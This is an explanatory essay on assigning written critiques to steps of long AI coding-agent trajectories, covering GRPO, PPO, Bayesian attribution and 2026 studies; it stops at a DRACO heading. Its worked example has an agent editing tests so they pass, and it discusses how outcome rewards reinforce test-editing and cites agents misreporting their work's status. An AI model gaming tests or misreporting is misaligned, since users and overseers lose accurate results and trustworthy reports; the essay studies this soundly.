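# Assigning a written critique to the right steps of a long AI agent trajectory

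## Agent trajectories, reinforcement learning and the credit assignment problem

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task on a computer by running commands, editing files or searching the web, reading what comes back, and deciding what to do next. A person who watches such a run, or uses its result, can often say in a few sentences what was good and bad about it. Developers would like to train agents on such critiques. But training changes the model's behaviour at particular steps in the run, and a critique seldom names the steps it concerns, so a person or program must first decide which steps each remark is about. That decision is an *attribution*, the assignment of a remark, or of blame or credit for an outcome, to one or more steps.

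### The record of a run

A *trajectory* is the full record of one run: the task, followed by every action and its result. A *step* is one agent turn, usually some reasoning and one tool call or message. *Self-Credit* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, writes a trajectory as a sequence of triples. At turn $t$, the model produces a thinking trace $I_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment. At the last turn, the model gives a final answer, and the whole sequence earns a single reward $R$, either 0 or 1. In software work, the environment is a codebase inside an isolated container. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the maker of the Cursor programming tool, treats the final state of that environment as the result of the run.

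Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the way a program parses dates. The agent takes eight steps:

1. It reads the failing test.
2. It reads the parser.
3. It corrects the parsing logic.
4. It renames a parameter of a public function, one that code elsewhere may call.
5. It runs the tests. Three others now fail, because they still use the old parameter name.
6. It edits those three tests.
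7. It reruns the tests, and all of them pass.
8. It reports openly that the interface and three tests changed.

This invented run is short by current standards. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects, the median run in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) took about 40 turns with a 30-billion-parameter model and a little over 70 with a 550-billion one. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cites a SWE-bench setup that averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The median coding trajectory in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) had only 36,000 tokens. Trajectories in *MindForge* (2026), where agents build whole programs without seeing the original source code, averaged 181.6 turns and ran to as many as 272,000 tokens. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer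 2.5* described training runs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. One of the longest sessions in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark in which a user keeps replying to the agent, contained 27 user messages and more than 1,000 agent steps. Someone who writes a paragraph about a session that long is unlikely to cite steps by number.

### From one score to a change in the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights. If the score was good, what the agent wrote becomes more probable in the same context; if it was bad, less probable. Policy-gradient methods make this adjustment directly, token by token, and the number that sets its direction and strength is the *advantage*.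 Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, set out the rule, in which token number $t$ of run $i$, here called $w_t$, moves the weights in proportion to

$$A_i \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(w_t \mid \text{the task and all earlier text}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$. The trainer adds up these pushes over all the tokens of a run and averages over runs. The gradient term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that token more likely. The advantage $A_i$ multiplies it, so a positive value reinforces the token and a negative one suppresses it. Only the agent's own words count: Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, mask tool outputs out of the calculation, since the policy did not write them. In the date-parsing run, training would act on the command that runs the tests and leave the test report alone.

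A widely used way to obtain the advantage is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The trainer samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and scores each one. The score here is an *outcome reward*, a single number $r_i$ for the whole trajectory, such as 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they do not. Each attempt's advantage is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

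$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} \qquad \text{for every token } t \text{ of attempt } i$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an attempt therefore counts as good or bad only relative to other attempts at the same prompt. This comparison removes the need for the second model that PPO, an older method, uses to estimate the expected score. The full objective also clips the effect of large changes in a token's probability and penalises drift from a reference model.

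Cursor later dropped the division by the standard deviation, because it magnifies trivial differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct. It also dropped a term that made the update depend on an attempt's length. Even with these changes, every token in an attempt receives the same number, because the token index $t$ appears only on the left of the equation. In the original experiments, an attempt was the solution to a mathematics problem and was at most 1,024 tokens long. A software run of 131,000 tokens is more than a hundred times longer, and all of its tokens still receive the same number.

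If an agent attempts the date-parsing task four times and only the eight-step run ends with all tests passing, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43. The eight-step run gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training then reinforces every step of the successful run equally, including the correct fix in step 3, the careless renaming in step 4 and the edited tests in step 6.

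A stricter grader does not solve this. If it restores the original test files before scoring, the three tests fail again and the eight-step run scores 0. If one of the other three attempts passes, every token of the run then gets an advantage of −0.58. Training discourages the edits to the tests, but it equally discourages the correct fix and the honest final report. If all four attempts receive the same score, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) counts this stall among the main weaknesses of learning from outcomes alone.

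### Good steps in failed runs, bad steps in successful ones

*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes the same two errors in general terms: training may reinforce redundant actions because the run succeeded, or suppress useful ones because it failed. Tao and colleagues give the example of a search agent that opens the right pages early, makes a mistake later and answers incorrectly. The early searches receive the same negative advantage as the mistake.

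*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct counts of how often this happens. Human experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories as correct, neutral or incorrect. Two experts worked on each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

| Task set | Correct steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in successful runs | Mean steps, failed / successful |
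|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 25.5% | 14.0% | 5.2 / 2.7 |
| GAIA (web research) | 27.1% | 12.4% | 7.8 / 4.0 |
| BFCL (tool calling over several turns) | 64.3% | 3.8% | 9.6 / 11.5 |
| τ²-Bench (long service conversations) | 47.3% | 8.0% | 15.8 / 12.6 |

In a typical failed τ²-Bench run, about seven of sixteen steps were correct, and an outcome reward would penalize all sixteen. Gandhi and colleagues write that failed trajectories contain mostly correct steps, but in these labels that is true of only one of the four task sets. However, the labelling rule lowers the count of correct steps. After a step goes wrong, annotators also mark every later step that depends on it as incorrect, even a competent one, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The trajectories are also much shorter than the coding runs above, so applying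 the percentages to runs of seventy or two hundred turns would require new labels.

Uniform credit is less crude than it looks in a single run, because training averages over many runs. A step that makes no difference to success appears in both passing and failing runs, so the updates that encourage it and those that discourage it roughly cancel. On average, training then favours steps that raise the chance of a good score. Cursor trained Composer 2 this way, applying the final reward to every token the model produced, even in runs so long that the model had to summarise its own progress several times. Cursor reports results on public benchmarks comparable to those of the leading systems of the time.

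However, the averaged signal gets noisier on longer runs, which contain more irrelevant steps whose pushes have to cancel. Zhang calls a single episode-wide score increasingly uninformative at agent lengths, where a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Cursor came to a similar view with its next model. An agent may call a tool that does not exist, get an error message, and then make hundreds of valid calls. The one mistake hardly changes the final reward, so training on that reward does little to remove it. For such cases, Cursor added a short written hint at the turn where the mistake occurred.

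More averaging does not correct conduct that the score does not measure. If the grader accepts edited tests, and agents that edit inconvenient tests pass more often, then training will on average reinforce editing tests, which is the correct update for that reward. Developers can adjust the score by hand. Cursor, for example, added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Each adjustment covers only a fault that someone has already noticed and written a rule for.

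### The credit assignment problem

The *credit assignment problem* is deciding which of many actions deserve the credit or blame for a result. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that each success involves a vast number of internal decisions. They define it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. This is hard because feedback tends to arrive late and with little information about causes, so a learner cannot easily tell a lucky result from one that good decisions produced.

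Zhang divides the problem for language-model agents into two levels, identifying which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn mattered. Assigning credit is harder here than in mathematical reasoning for three reasons. The written record may omit parts of the environment that affected the result, it is often impossible to return to the middle of a run and try something else under identical conditions, and many intermediate steps have no right answer that a program can check. Zhang's survey counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main contribution is a new way of assigning credit. Some train a separate *process reward model* to score individual steps. Most work in the field starts from the final outcome and works backwards.

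### What a critique adds

A critique starts from different evidence. The user in the date-parsing case looks at the result and writes:

> The parsing fix is right. But you should have checked who calls the function before renaming anything, and you shouldn't have touched the tests. I only learned about the interface change from your last message.

These three sentences contain four *claims*, or separable judgements within a critique. Unlike a reward of 0 or 1, they identify places in the run (the parsing fix, the renaming and the tests), imply why the renaming was risky (other code may call the function and break), and give a better action (looking for callers first).

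Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, compare rewards and text by how much information they carry. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Identifying one step in a run of 64 takes six bits, and describing what was wrong with it takes more. Text can locate an error, name the constraint it violated or suggest a repair, and it takes less work to produce than a full demonstration. Hübotter and colleagues make the same argument from program errors. A message that reports a division by zero on line 73 shows what went wrong, not just that the program failed. Both groups study attempts far shorter than an agent's working session, and their feedback comes from automated judges, failing tests and error messages. Their work supports the general point that text holds more usable information than a score, but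 it does not show how useful a person's loose remarks about a hundred-step run would be.

Training also has to preserve the extra information. If a grader turns the user's three sentences into one mark, say 0.5 for a mixed review, GRPO applies that mark to all eight steps and no longer distinguishes the praise for step 3 from the complaint about step 6. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) provides some experimental support for keeping them separate. When the feedback followed a solver model's work step by step, training suppressed the erroneous steps and reinforced the correct ones around them. When the feedback was a complete reference solution, training suppressed even fully correct work, partly because the solver had written its solution in a different style. The two kinds of feedback differ in content as well as alignment, so the experiment does not isolate the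 effect of placement, but it does show that helpful text can produce a harmful signal at steps that contain no error.

Assigning a claim to the wrong step, a *misattribution*, can be worse than spreading it across many steps. The complaint about touching the tests concerns step 6. Steps 5 and 7 also involve the tests, and penalizing those steps teaches the agent to run the tests less often. The remark about the last message is riskier still, because a reader who matches words to steps would attach it to step 8, where the agent told the user the truth.

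## What a written critique points to

Only one of the user's four claims about the date-parsing run, "you shouldn't have touched the tests", identifies the action at fault. A reader still has to infer that "touched" means "edited" rather than "read" or "ran".

Other claims require more inference. The table lists six common kinds, using some remarks from the user and some invented ones about the same run. A claim's *target steps* are the steps it is about, or the steps where a change would address it.

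| Kind of claim | Example | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Names an action | "You shouldn't have touched the tests" | Step 6 |
| Describes an action by its effect | "Our plugins will break now" | Step 4 |
| Objects to an omission | "You should have checked who calls the function" | Step 4, or the gap before it |
| Objects to a recurring pattern | "You keep changing things I didn't ask about" | Steps 4 and 6 together |
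| Judges only the result | "I can't merge this" | No particular step |
| Praises | "The parsing fix is right" | Step 3, perhaps with steps 1 and 2 |

The kinds overlap, since a person can also praise an omission ("thanks for leaving the config file alone"). It is often unclear which steps praise covers. The agent wrote the parsing fix in step 3, but it probably couldn't have got the fix right without first reading the test and the parser in steps 1 and 2. The user may never have thought about those steps, and whether they share the credit is a matter of judgement.

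### Omissions

The agent never searched for callers during the run, though it should have done so just before step 4. Changing step 4 would satisfy the claim, because the agent could have used that turn to search instead of renaming.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Failure as a Process*, when they labelled 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. In 34.4% of those runs, the decisive error was acting on an unverified assumption or acting before a basic check. A missing check has no step of its own, so the label goes to the step where the agent went ahead without it. In one run, the error was the agent's unchecked conclusion that it lacked permission to create a directory, which it drew from a message that the program `sudo` was not found. It then built the directory somewhere else.

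The convention is workable, but training that makes step 4 less probable only discourages the careless renaming, without singling out the search for callers as the better action. A label for an omission therefore needs to give both a place in the run and the action that was missing there. The judge model that Gandhi and colleagues use identifies the steps responsible for each criterion it scores, so a missing action can shift credit between steps only if the judge attributes it to some step.

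The user's last claim is also about an omission, although its wording refers to the honest report in step 8. The user objects that the agent renamed a public parameter in step 4 and then worked through steps 5, 6 and 7 without mentioning it. If the agent had reported the change right after step 4, the user would have had no such complaint. Removing the report from step 8 would only have meant that the user learned of the change even later, or never.

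A rule that ignored complaints about final messages would fail when the message itself is the fault, as it may well be when an agent misreports the status of its own work, such as whether it succeeded. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back against the agent. The agent had misreported the status of its work in 22.6% of these episodes.

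### Where an error was made, where it showed, and where it could be repaired

A critique of a single mistake can point to any of several steps. Zhao and colleagues mark three steps in each failed run: the *decisive error*, which led to the failure; the step after which the agent never recovered; and the first observable sign that something was wrong.

In one of their cases, an agent tried to move into a project's repository at step 2. The command failed silently, and the agent took the lack of an error message as a sign of success. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong directory, where it then built an entire website. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when a Git command failed because there was no repository. A user might complain that "the commit failed", which describes step 23, or that "you built everything in the wrong folder", which describes the sixteen steps before it. The step to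 correct is step 2, which neither complaint mentions.

In half of the 1,184 runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Half had passed the point of no recovery by about step 12, and half had shown a visible sign by about step 16. The median run lasted 27 steps. A person who comments on what they saw go wrong will therefore often point to a step several steps too late. The number of steps left for recovery after the decisive error varied widely, from none in 39% of the runs to more than ten in 239 runs.

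These labels are careful but have limits. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted them, and two people then reviewed each run separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was between 0.78 and 0.94 depending on the label. Reviewers who start from the same draft probably agree more than reviewers who start from nothing. The point of no recovery shows only that the agent did not recover, not that it could not have. The method also looks for one decisive error per failed run, whereas a critic may have several complaints, including about runs that succeeded. The same study found that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error that the agent later overcame.

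The order can also differ. In the date-parsing run, the agent made its mistake in step 4, when it renamed a parameter, and the mistake showed in step 5, when three tests failed. In step 6, the agent could still have easily repaired the mistake by restoring the old name, but it edited the tests instead. A critic might write "you shouldn't have renamed it", "the tests broke", or "when the tests broke, you should have put the name back". All three comments concern the same mistake, but the first calls for a change to step 4, the second only describes the failure in step 5, and the third calls for a change to step 6.

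### The task as a probability

A reader who assigns a claim to steps is combining two kinds of evidence: how well the words fit a step, and how likely that step was to be at fault in the first place. Bayes' rule puts the two together. For a claim $c$ about a trajectory $\tau$, and a candidate set of steps $S$,

$$P(S \mid c, \tau) = \frac{P(c \mid S, \tau)\; P(S \mid \tau)}{\sum_{S'} P(c \mid S', \tau)\; P(S' \mid \tau)}$$

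$P(c \mid S, \tau)$ is the probability that a critic who had the steps $S$ in mind would write the claim $c$. $P(S \mid \tau)$ is the probability, before anyone reads the claim, that $S$ contains the fault (or, for praise, the merit). The denominator adds up their product over all candidate sets so that the resulting probabilities sum to one.

The user's last claim shows why both factors matter. Suppose that there are only three candidates, with invented numbers:

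| Candidate set | Fit with the words | Probability of fault | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {4}: the renaming | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 22% |
| {5, 6, 7}: the silence afterwards | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 52% |
| {8}: the final report | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 26% |

The critique is twice as likely to be about the agent's silence as about its final report. The wording alone strongly favors the report, because the user mentions it, but an honest report is seldom a fault. The 52% on steps 5 and 7 reflects the missing message and does not mean that running the tests there was wrong.

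A critique must be matched to sets of steps because some claims, such as those about recurring patterns, concern several steps at once. Eight steps have 256 possible sets and seventy have about $10^{21}$, so an exact calculation over all sets is impractical. A practical method must score steps one by one or start from a short list of candidates.

The right answer can also be no step at all, when no step deserves the claim. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, allows for this case. It uses a model to label users' replies, recording what the user expressed separately from whether it was fair, since a user may reject work that followed the instructions correctly.

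A reader who relies too much on the critique's words will blame the final report, while one who relies too much on their own view of the run will mostly ignore the critique. Tang and colleagues found the second error when they used GPT-5.4 to extract episodes of pushback from session logs. The model sometimes reported a fault because the agent had not met the model's own standard of good conduct, although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. A second pass checked each of the 29,896 extracted episodes against its evidence and discarded 46% of them, for this and other reasons.

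A reader also needs the agent's instructions to judge fault. Editing a test, for example, is fine if the user asked for it. Zhao and colleagues showed a monitoring model the opening part of a run and asked whether the run could no longer succeed. When the agent had ignored a requirement, the monitor caught 3% of failures if given only the task's name and 22% if also given the core requirements. The two probabilities therefore depend on both the actions and the instructions, including any rules the user set hours earlier.

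### Earlier approaches: reaction time, then words

Researchers who trained agents on human approval met a simpler version of this problem long before language models. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a framework in which a person watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. When the agent acts several times a second, the keypress comes after the moment it concerns. Knox and Stone define a step's credit as the probability that the person was reacting to that step, and calculate it from how long people take to react:

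$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds before the keypress and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it, and $f$ is the probability density of the delay. In one experiment, a simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the keypress falls exactly at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. This is a simpler version of the task above, using timing instead of words to identify a single step instead of a set. It assumes that every signal concerns exactly one step, which Knox and Stone concede is sometimes false.

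*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents COACH, an algorithm that spreads feedback backwards with an *eligibility trace*. The trace is a running record of recent actions in which each action's weight shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9, an action ten steps back keeps about a third of its weight. The algorithm first skips back a fixed number of steps to allow for the trainer's reaction time of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, or 6 to 24 decisions on a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds. It keeps several traces with different rates of decay, and the trainer controls how far back the feedback reaches by choosing among them.

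MacGlashan and colleagues also found that people rate an action relative to what they have come to expect. Online participants tried to train a virtual dog whose behaviour was scripted, rating each move from −50 to 50. In the last round, the same first move received an average rating of +9.8 if the dog's earlier behaviour had been bad, −18.3 if it had been mediocre and −10.8 if it had been good. A remark like "good, you ran the tests this time" also depends on earlier runs, so someone who has only the current trajectory may misjudge what the critic is praising.

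Keypresses carry no content. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, let people write whatever they liked. In 104 pairs, one person steered a robot for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes, and the other, who could see what each shape was worth, then sent messages. The learning algorithm gives each piece of a message a sentiment score $\zeta$ and works out which features $\mathbf{f}$ of the task it concerns. It then looks for reward weights $w$ such that $\zeta \approx \mathbf{f}^\top w$. Where it looks for the features depends on the form of the feedback:

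- *Evaluative* feedback ("good job") concerns everything the learner did in that round.
- *Imperative* feedback ("top left would have been better") concerns actions that the learner should have taken, which may appear nowhere in the record.
- *Descriptive* feedback ("I think yellow is bad") concerns a feature, wherever it occurs.

Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of the rounds, descriptive feedback in 34% and imperative feedback in 6%. The best of three artificial learners reached 42.8% of the maximum score with live human teachers. Human learners reached 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing the running score.

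The three forms carry over well to critiques of agents. "You should have checked who calls the function" is imperative, and "I don't want you editing tests" is descriptive and applies to every step with that feature. But the experiment involved almost no need to locate the step at fault. Each round consisted of one choice among 124 combinations of objects, so blaming the round was the same as blaming the choice. The method for reading sentiment would also work poorly on a complaint as polite as the user's last one. The best learner treated neutral wording as approval, because teachers often just named what they wanted ("pink circles"). "I only learned about the interface change from your last message" contains no blaming words, so a learner with that rule might well count it as praise.

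In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) combined the two kinds of clue, using the user's words to choose a better action and the moment the user pressed a stop button to locate the mistake. The user watches a robot arm, stops it when it goes wrong, and types what it should have done. The researchers assume that the mistake lies in the last one or two seconds before the stop. From a list of possible movements, a language model picks the one that best fits the correction, and their system, OLAF, substitutes it for the robot's actions throughout that window. The success rate rose by 20% on average.

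The timing in these systems depends on a person reacting while the agent works. A critique written ten minutes after an hour-long run comes too late to fall within a plausible reaction window for any step. Stretching the window to cover the hour would spread the credit over the whole run, which is the uniform assignment that the critique was supposed to improve on. The order of the critique's sentences is only a weak clue to which steps they refer to, since people may start with whatever bothers them most. Knox and Stone anticipated this limit and left for future work the tasks in which the trainer cannot judge behaviour promptly because it is hidden or its results come late.

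When a user replies during a session, the timing of the reply gives some indication of which steps it is about. Interruptions give the closest timing because they come while the agent is still working, but they are uncommon. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of logs from developers who agreed to share them, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in about 46%.

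### What people write about real runs

Several 2026 studies collect large numbers of such human remarks, nearly all about coding agents. The studies differ in how closely they tie each remark to the agent's work.

Baumann and colleagues sort users' messages into corrections, rejections and failure reports, without recording which action each one concerns. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, divide conversations into segments, each containing one request and all the agent's work on it, and note whether the user's next message shows signs such as a correction, frustration or a request to undo the work. They observe that feedback is rare and usually comes at the end, well after the user first felt pleased or annoyed. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, study pull requests,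 which are proposed code changes that other developers review before accepting them. They link each comment to the session in which the agent responds to it, but not to the earlier steps that prompted it.

| Study | Material | Human remarks | What each remark is tied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 coding sessions | Over 229,000 user prompts | The exchange it belongs to |
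| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 coding sessions | 16,118 episodes of pushback | Quotations with turn numbers |
| *The Verification Horizon* | 125,528 trajectories from engineers at one company | Replies, with 535,737 labelled rounds | The whole previous response |
| Wang and colleagues | 38,241 conversations with coding agents | Follow-up messages of eight kinds | A segment of work |
| Sohail and colleagues | 7,581 pull requests by GitHub Copilot | Comments on 3,205 of them | The session that follows |

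*The Verification Horizon* goes furthest towards training. A model labels each reply to the agent as positive, neutral or negative, and that label is applied to every token of the agent's previous response. The labels are 76.6% neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, so an agent that learned from replies alone would seldom learn what it did right. The labelling model tends to mark ambiguous replies as neutral, and the preference training leaves out neutral stretches. A complaint that expresses no blame would therefore probably be left out, which at least avoids blaming the wrong step. The labelling model could not have chosen a step anyway, because the pipeline removes the agent's reasoning and most tool output before the model reads the conversation.

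Assigning a reply to the whole previous response is reasonable when the response is short. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the median turn with Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds. But one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and in a turn that long the label covers both good and bad steps, as an outcome reward does. The assumption that a reply concerns only the latest response is also doubtful. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents, a model checks whether a person is objecting to what the agent did "in its last turn or earlier". The model outputs the kind of objection but not which turn it concerns.

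Tang and colleagues come closest to locating the fault. Each episode includes quotations with turn numbers, and the model reads the whole session because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 episodes to be genuine. They checked that the quotations were real and that the developer had objected, not whether the quoted turns contain the mistake. A single turn can also contain a lot of work, and in very long sessions the pipeline cuts each long agent turn to 500 characters.

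The dataset in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) links 339 programming solutions to the trajectories that produced them and to 882 review comments. The structure is right, but the critic is unsuitable because it did not experience the run. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the comments by comparing each solution with a reference solution, so they concern the finished code.

No public dataset for coding agents, web agents or robots appears to have people criticise a long run in their own words and then mark the steps they meant. Without one, nobody can say how often a person or a model assigns human prose to the right steps, or how often two people would agree. The messages in these collections also differ from a critique written afterwards, because developers mostly write them to get the next piece of work done. Sohail and colleagues describe many of the comments they read as small, focused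 requests. A critique of a finished run may contain more praise, more complaints about patterns and more omissions, but no study has counted them.

### Asking the critic for the target

The critic usually knows what a claim refers to, so it is easiest to settle this while the critique is being written. Code review already does this in part. Some of the comments that Sohail and colleagues collected are inline, meaning that a reviewer attached them to particular lines of the change. Since the trajectory records every edit, a program could often trace such a line back to the step that wrote it. That would place "you shouldn't have touched the tests" at step 6 with little doubt. It would help less with the search that never happened, which left no line to comment on, or with an approach that the agent tried and later deleted.

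A tool could instead show the trajectory and let the critic attach a comment to a step or highlight part of it. But people can highlight only what they noticed. In the website case, a user would most naturally mark the Git error at step 23, twenty-one steps after the mistake. In the date-parsing run, the user might highlight the sentence in the final report that mentions the interface change, which would attach the complaint to the one step it doesn't apply to. A better form would have one field for where the critic noticed the problem and another for where the agent should have acted differently, and the second field would accept a gap between two steps.

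The third option is to ask the user, which is most useful when the leading candidates are close in probability and would lead to different training. In the worked example, the silence had a probability of 52% and the other two candidates shared the remaining 48%. Asking "Would it have been enough to tell you straight after the renaming?" splits these almost evenly, which is about the best a yes-or-no question can do. "Which step did you mean?" is a worse question because it leaves the whole assignment to the user. Agents rarely ask at present. Claude Code stopped for clarification in about 3% of the turns that Baumann and colleagues analysed, and it asked those questions during the work, not in response to a critique.

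All three methods take the critic's time, and the first two work best if the critic is willing to open the trajectory. Someone who has only used the result of a thousand-step session can explain what disappointed them and answer a question about it, but may not know which steps caused the problem. In that case, someone or something else has to read the run.

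## Turning a critique into step rewards with a language model

In most designs, a language model receives the trajectory with some judgements about it, and for each judgement it names the steps responsible. A fixed formula then turns these citations into a reward or an advantage for every step. The formula also determines things the critique leaves open, such as what happens to uncited steps and whether praise can reinforce a step in a failed run.

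The evidence for such designs comes from studies that each cover only part of the problem. Text2Grad has used human comments, but only on short texts. DRACO and FAULT train agents, but only with judgements written by models. Research on dialogue covers half-hour conversations, but it starts from people's ratings rather than written critiques.

### Text2Grad: matching a critique to phrases

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models on critiques of single responses. Each response is a summary of a Reddit post, a short program, or an answer to a question. OpenAI's GPT-4o reasons about the response's quality, writes a one-paragraph critique, and lists "good spans" and "poor spans", which are phrases copied word for word from the response. The prompt requires the critique to support every span. A program then finds the phrases and gives each token in a good span a reward of +1,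 each token in a poor span −1, and every other token 0.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, learns from these examples to write both the critique and the list of spans. It then serves as the reward model. The policy writes new responses, the reward model critiques each one, and PPO trains the policy on the resulting token rewards.

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, does not compare attempts with each other as GRPO does. It trains a *value function* to forecast, at every token, how much reward is still to come, and compares what happened with the forecast:

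$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \,\big(r_{t+l} + \gamma V_{t+l+1} - V_{t+l}\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, including a penalty for drifting from the original model, and $V_t$ is the forecast just before that token. The bracket measures how much better or worse one token turned out than expected. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a surprise travels. The policy then maximizes

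$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. When the advantage is positive, the clipping removes any further gain once the ratio passes $1+\epsilon$, so a single batch cannot change the model too much. A negative advantage works the same way in the other direction.

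Text2Grad places rewards at the phrases they concern, whereas PPO training on a single score places that score at the last token. Wang and colleagues calculate that with $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, a reward placed 20 tokens before the end carries about 2.8 times the weight it would have if it arrived only at the end.

The table compares the reward model's labels with GPT-4o's to show how well the reward model finds the right phrases. Precision is the share of the tokens marked by the reward model that GPT-4o had marked the same way, and recall is the share of GPT-4o's marked tokens that the reward model found.

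| Task | Praised tokens: precision / recall | Criticised tokens: precision / recall | Approval by human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.58 / 0.43 | 86% |
| Answers to open questions | 0.66 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.22 | 82% |
| Code | 0.64 / 0.68 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 94% |

The reward model does best on code, perhaps because GPT-4o saw the test results when it labelled the programs. On open questions, GPT-4o had not criticised more than half of the tokens that the reward model criticised, and the reward model missed almost four-fifths of the tokens that GPT-4o had criticised. The human annotators, who checked 100 examples per task, were much more favourable, but they were judging whether a proposed span was correct and fitted the critique, which is easier than finding the span independently. Two readers can also correctly pick different phrases for the same complaint.

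Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall, since a reward with the wrong sign pushes the model in the wrong direction, while a missing one only slows learning. Training with labels of this quality worked. On summaries, Text2Grad scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written reference, against 0.262 for PPO with a single score per response. On code, it solved 66.1% of problems on average, against 62.5% for PPO and 61.1% for the untrained model. When GPT-4o labelled spans without first reasoning and writing a critique, the code result dropped to 59.2%, below that of the untrained model.

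Labelling more tokens did not help either. A version that labelled about 70% of the tokens, instead of 30%, scored 0.196 on summaries, almost the same as the model before reinforcement learning (0.195). Wang and colleagues found that many of these labels were on verbs and function words that had little effect on the summary's quality. If the same holds for agents, a reader that has to grade every step may do more harm than one that grades only the steps a claim concerns.

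Wang and colleagues also trained a version on the human-written comments in the summary dataset instead of GPT-4o's critiques. It scored 0.286, close to the full method and well above PPO with a single score. They give no margin of error for this version's scores, so we can't conclude much from the small gap between human and model critiques. But the result shows that ordinary comments, once they are attached to phrases, can train a model about as well as critiques written for the purpose.

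None of this involved an agent. The answers to open questions averaged 276 tokens, while the coding runs in Zhang's survey averaged 131,000. A summary has no tool output, and its mistakes don't show up twenty steps later. The texts are also short enough for a reader to see every phrase a comment might refer to.

Omissions also work differently in a short text. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a character's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. The poor spans are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Neither phrase is inaccurate, but the prompt lets GPT-4o mark a phrase as poor if more important content could replace it. That is reasonable for a summary, where space is limited. In the date-parsing run, however, reading the parser did not prevent the agent from searching for callers, so penalizing steps like that one for the omission would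 teach it nothing useful.

### DRACO: citing steps for each verdict

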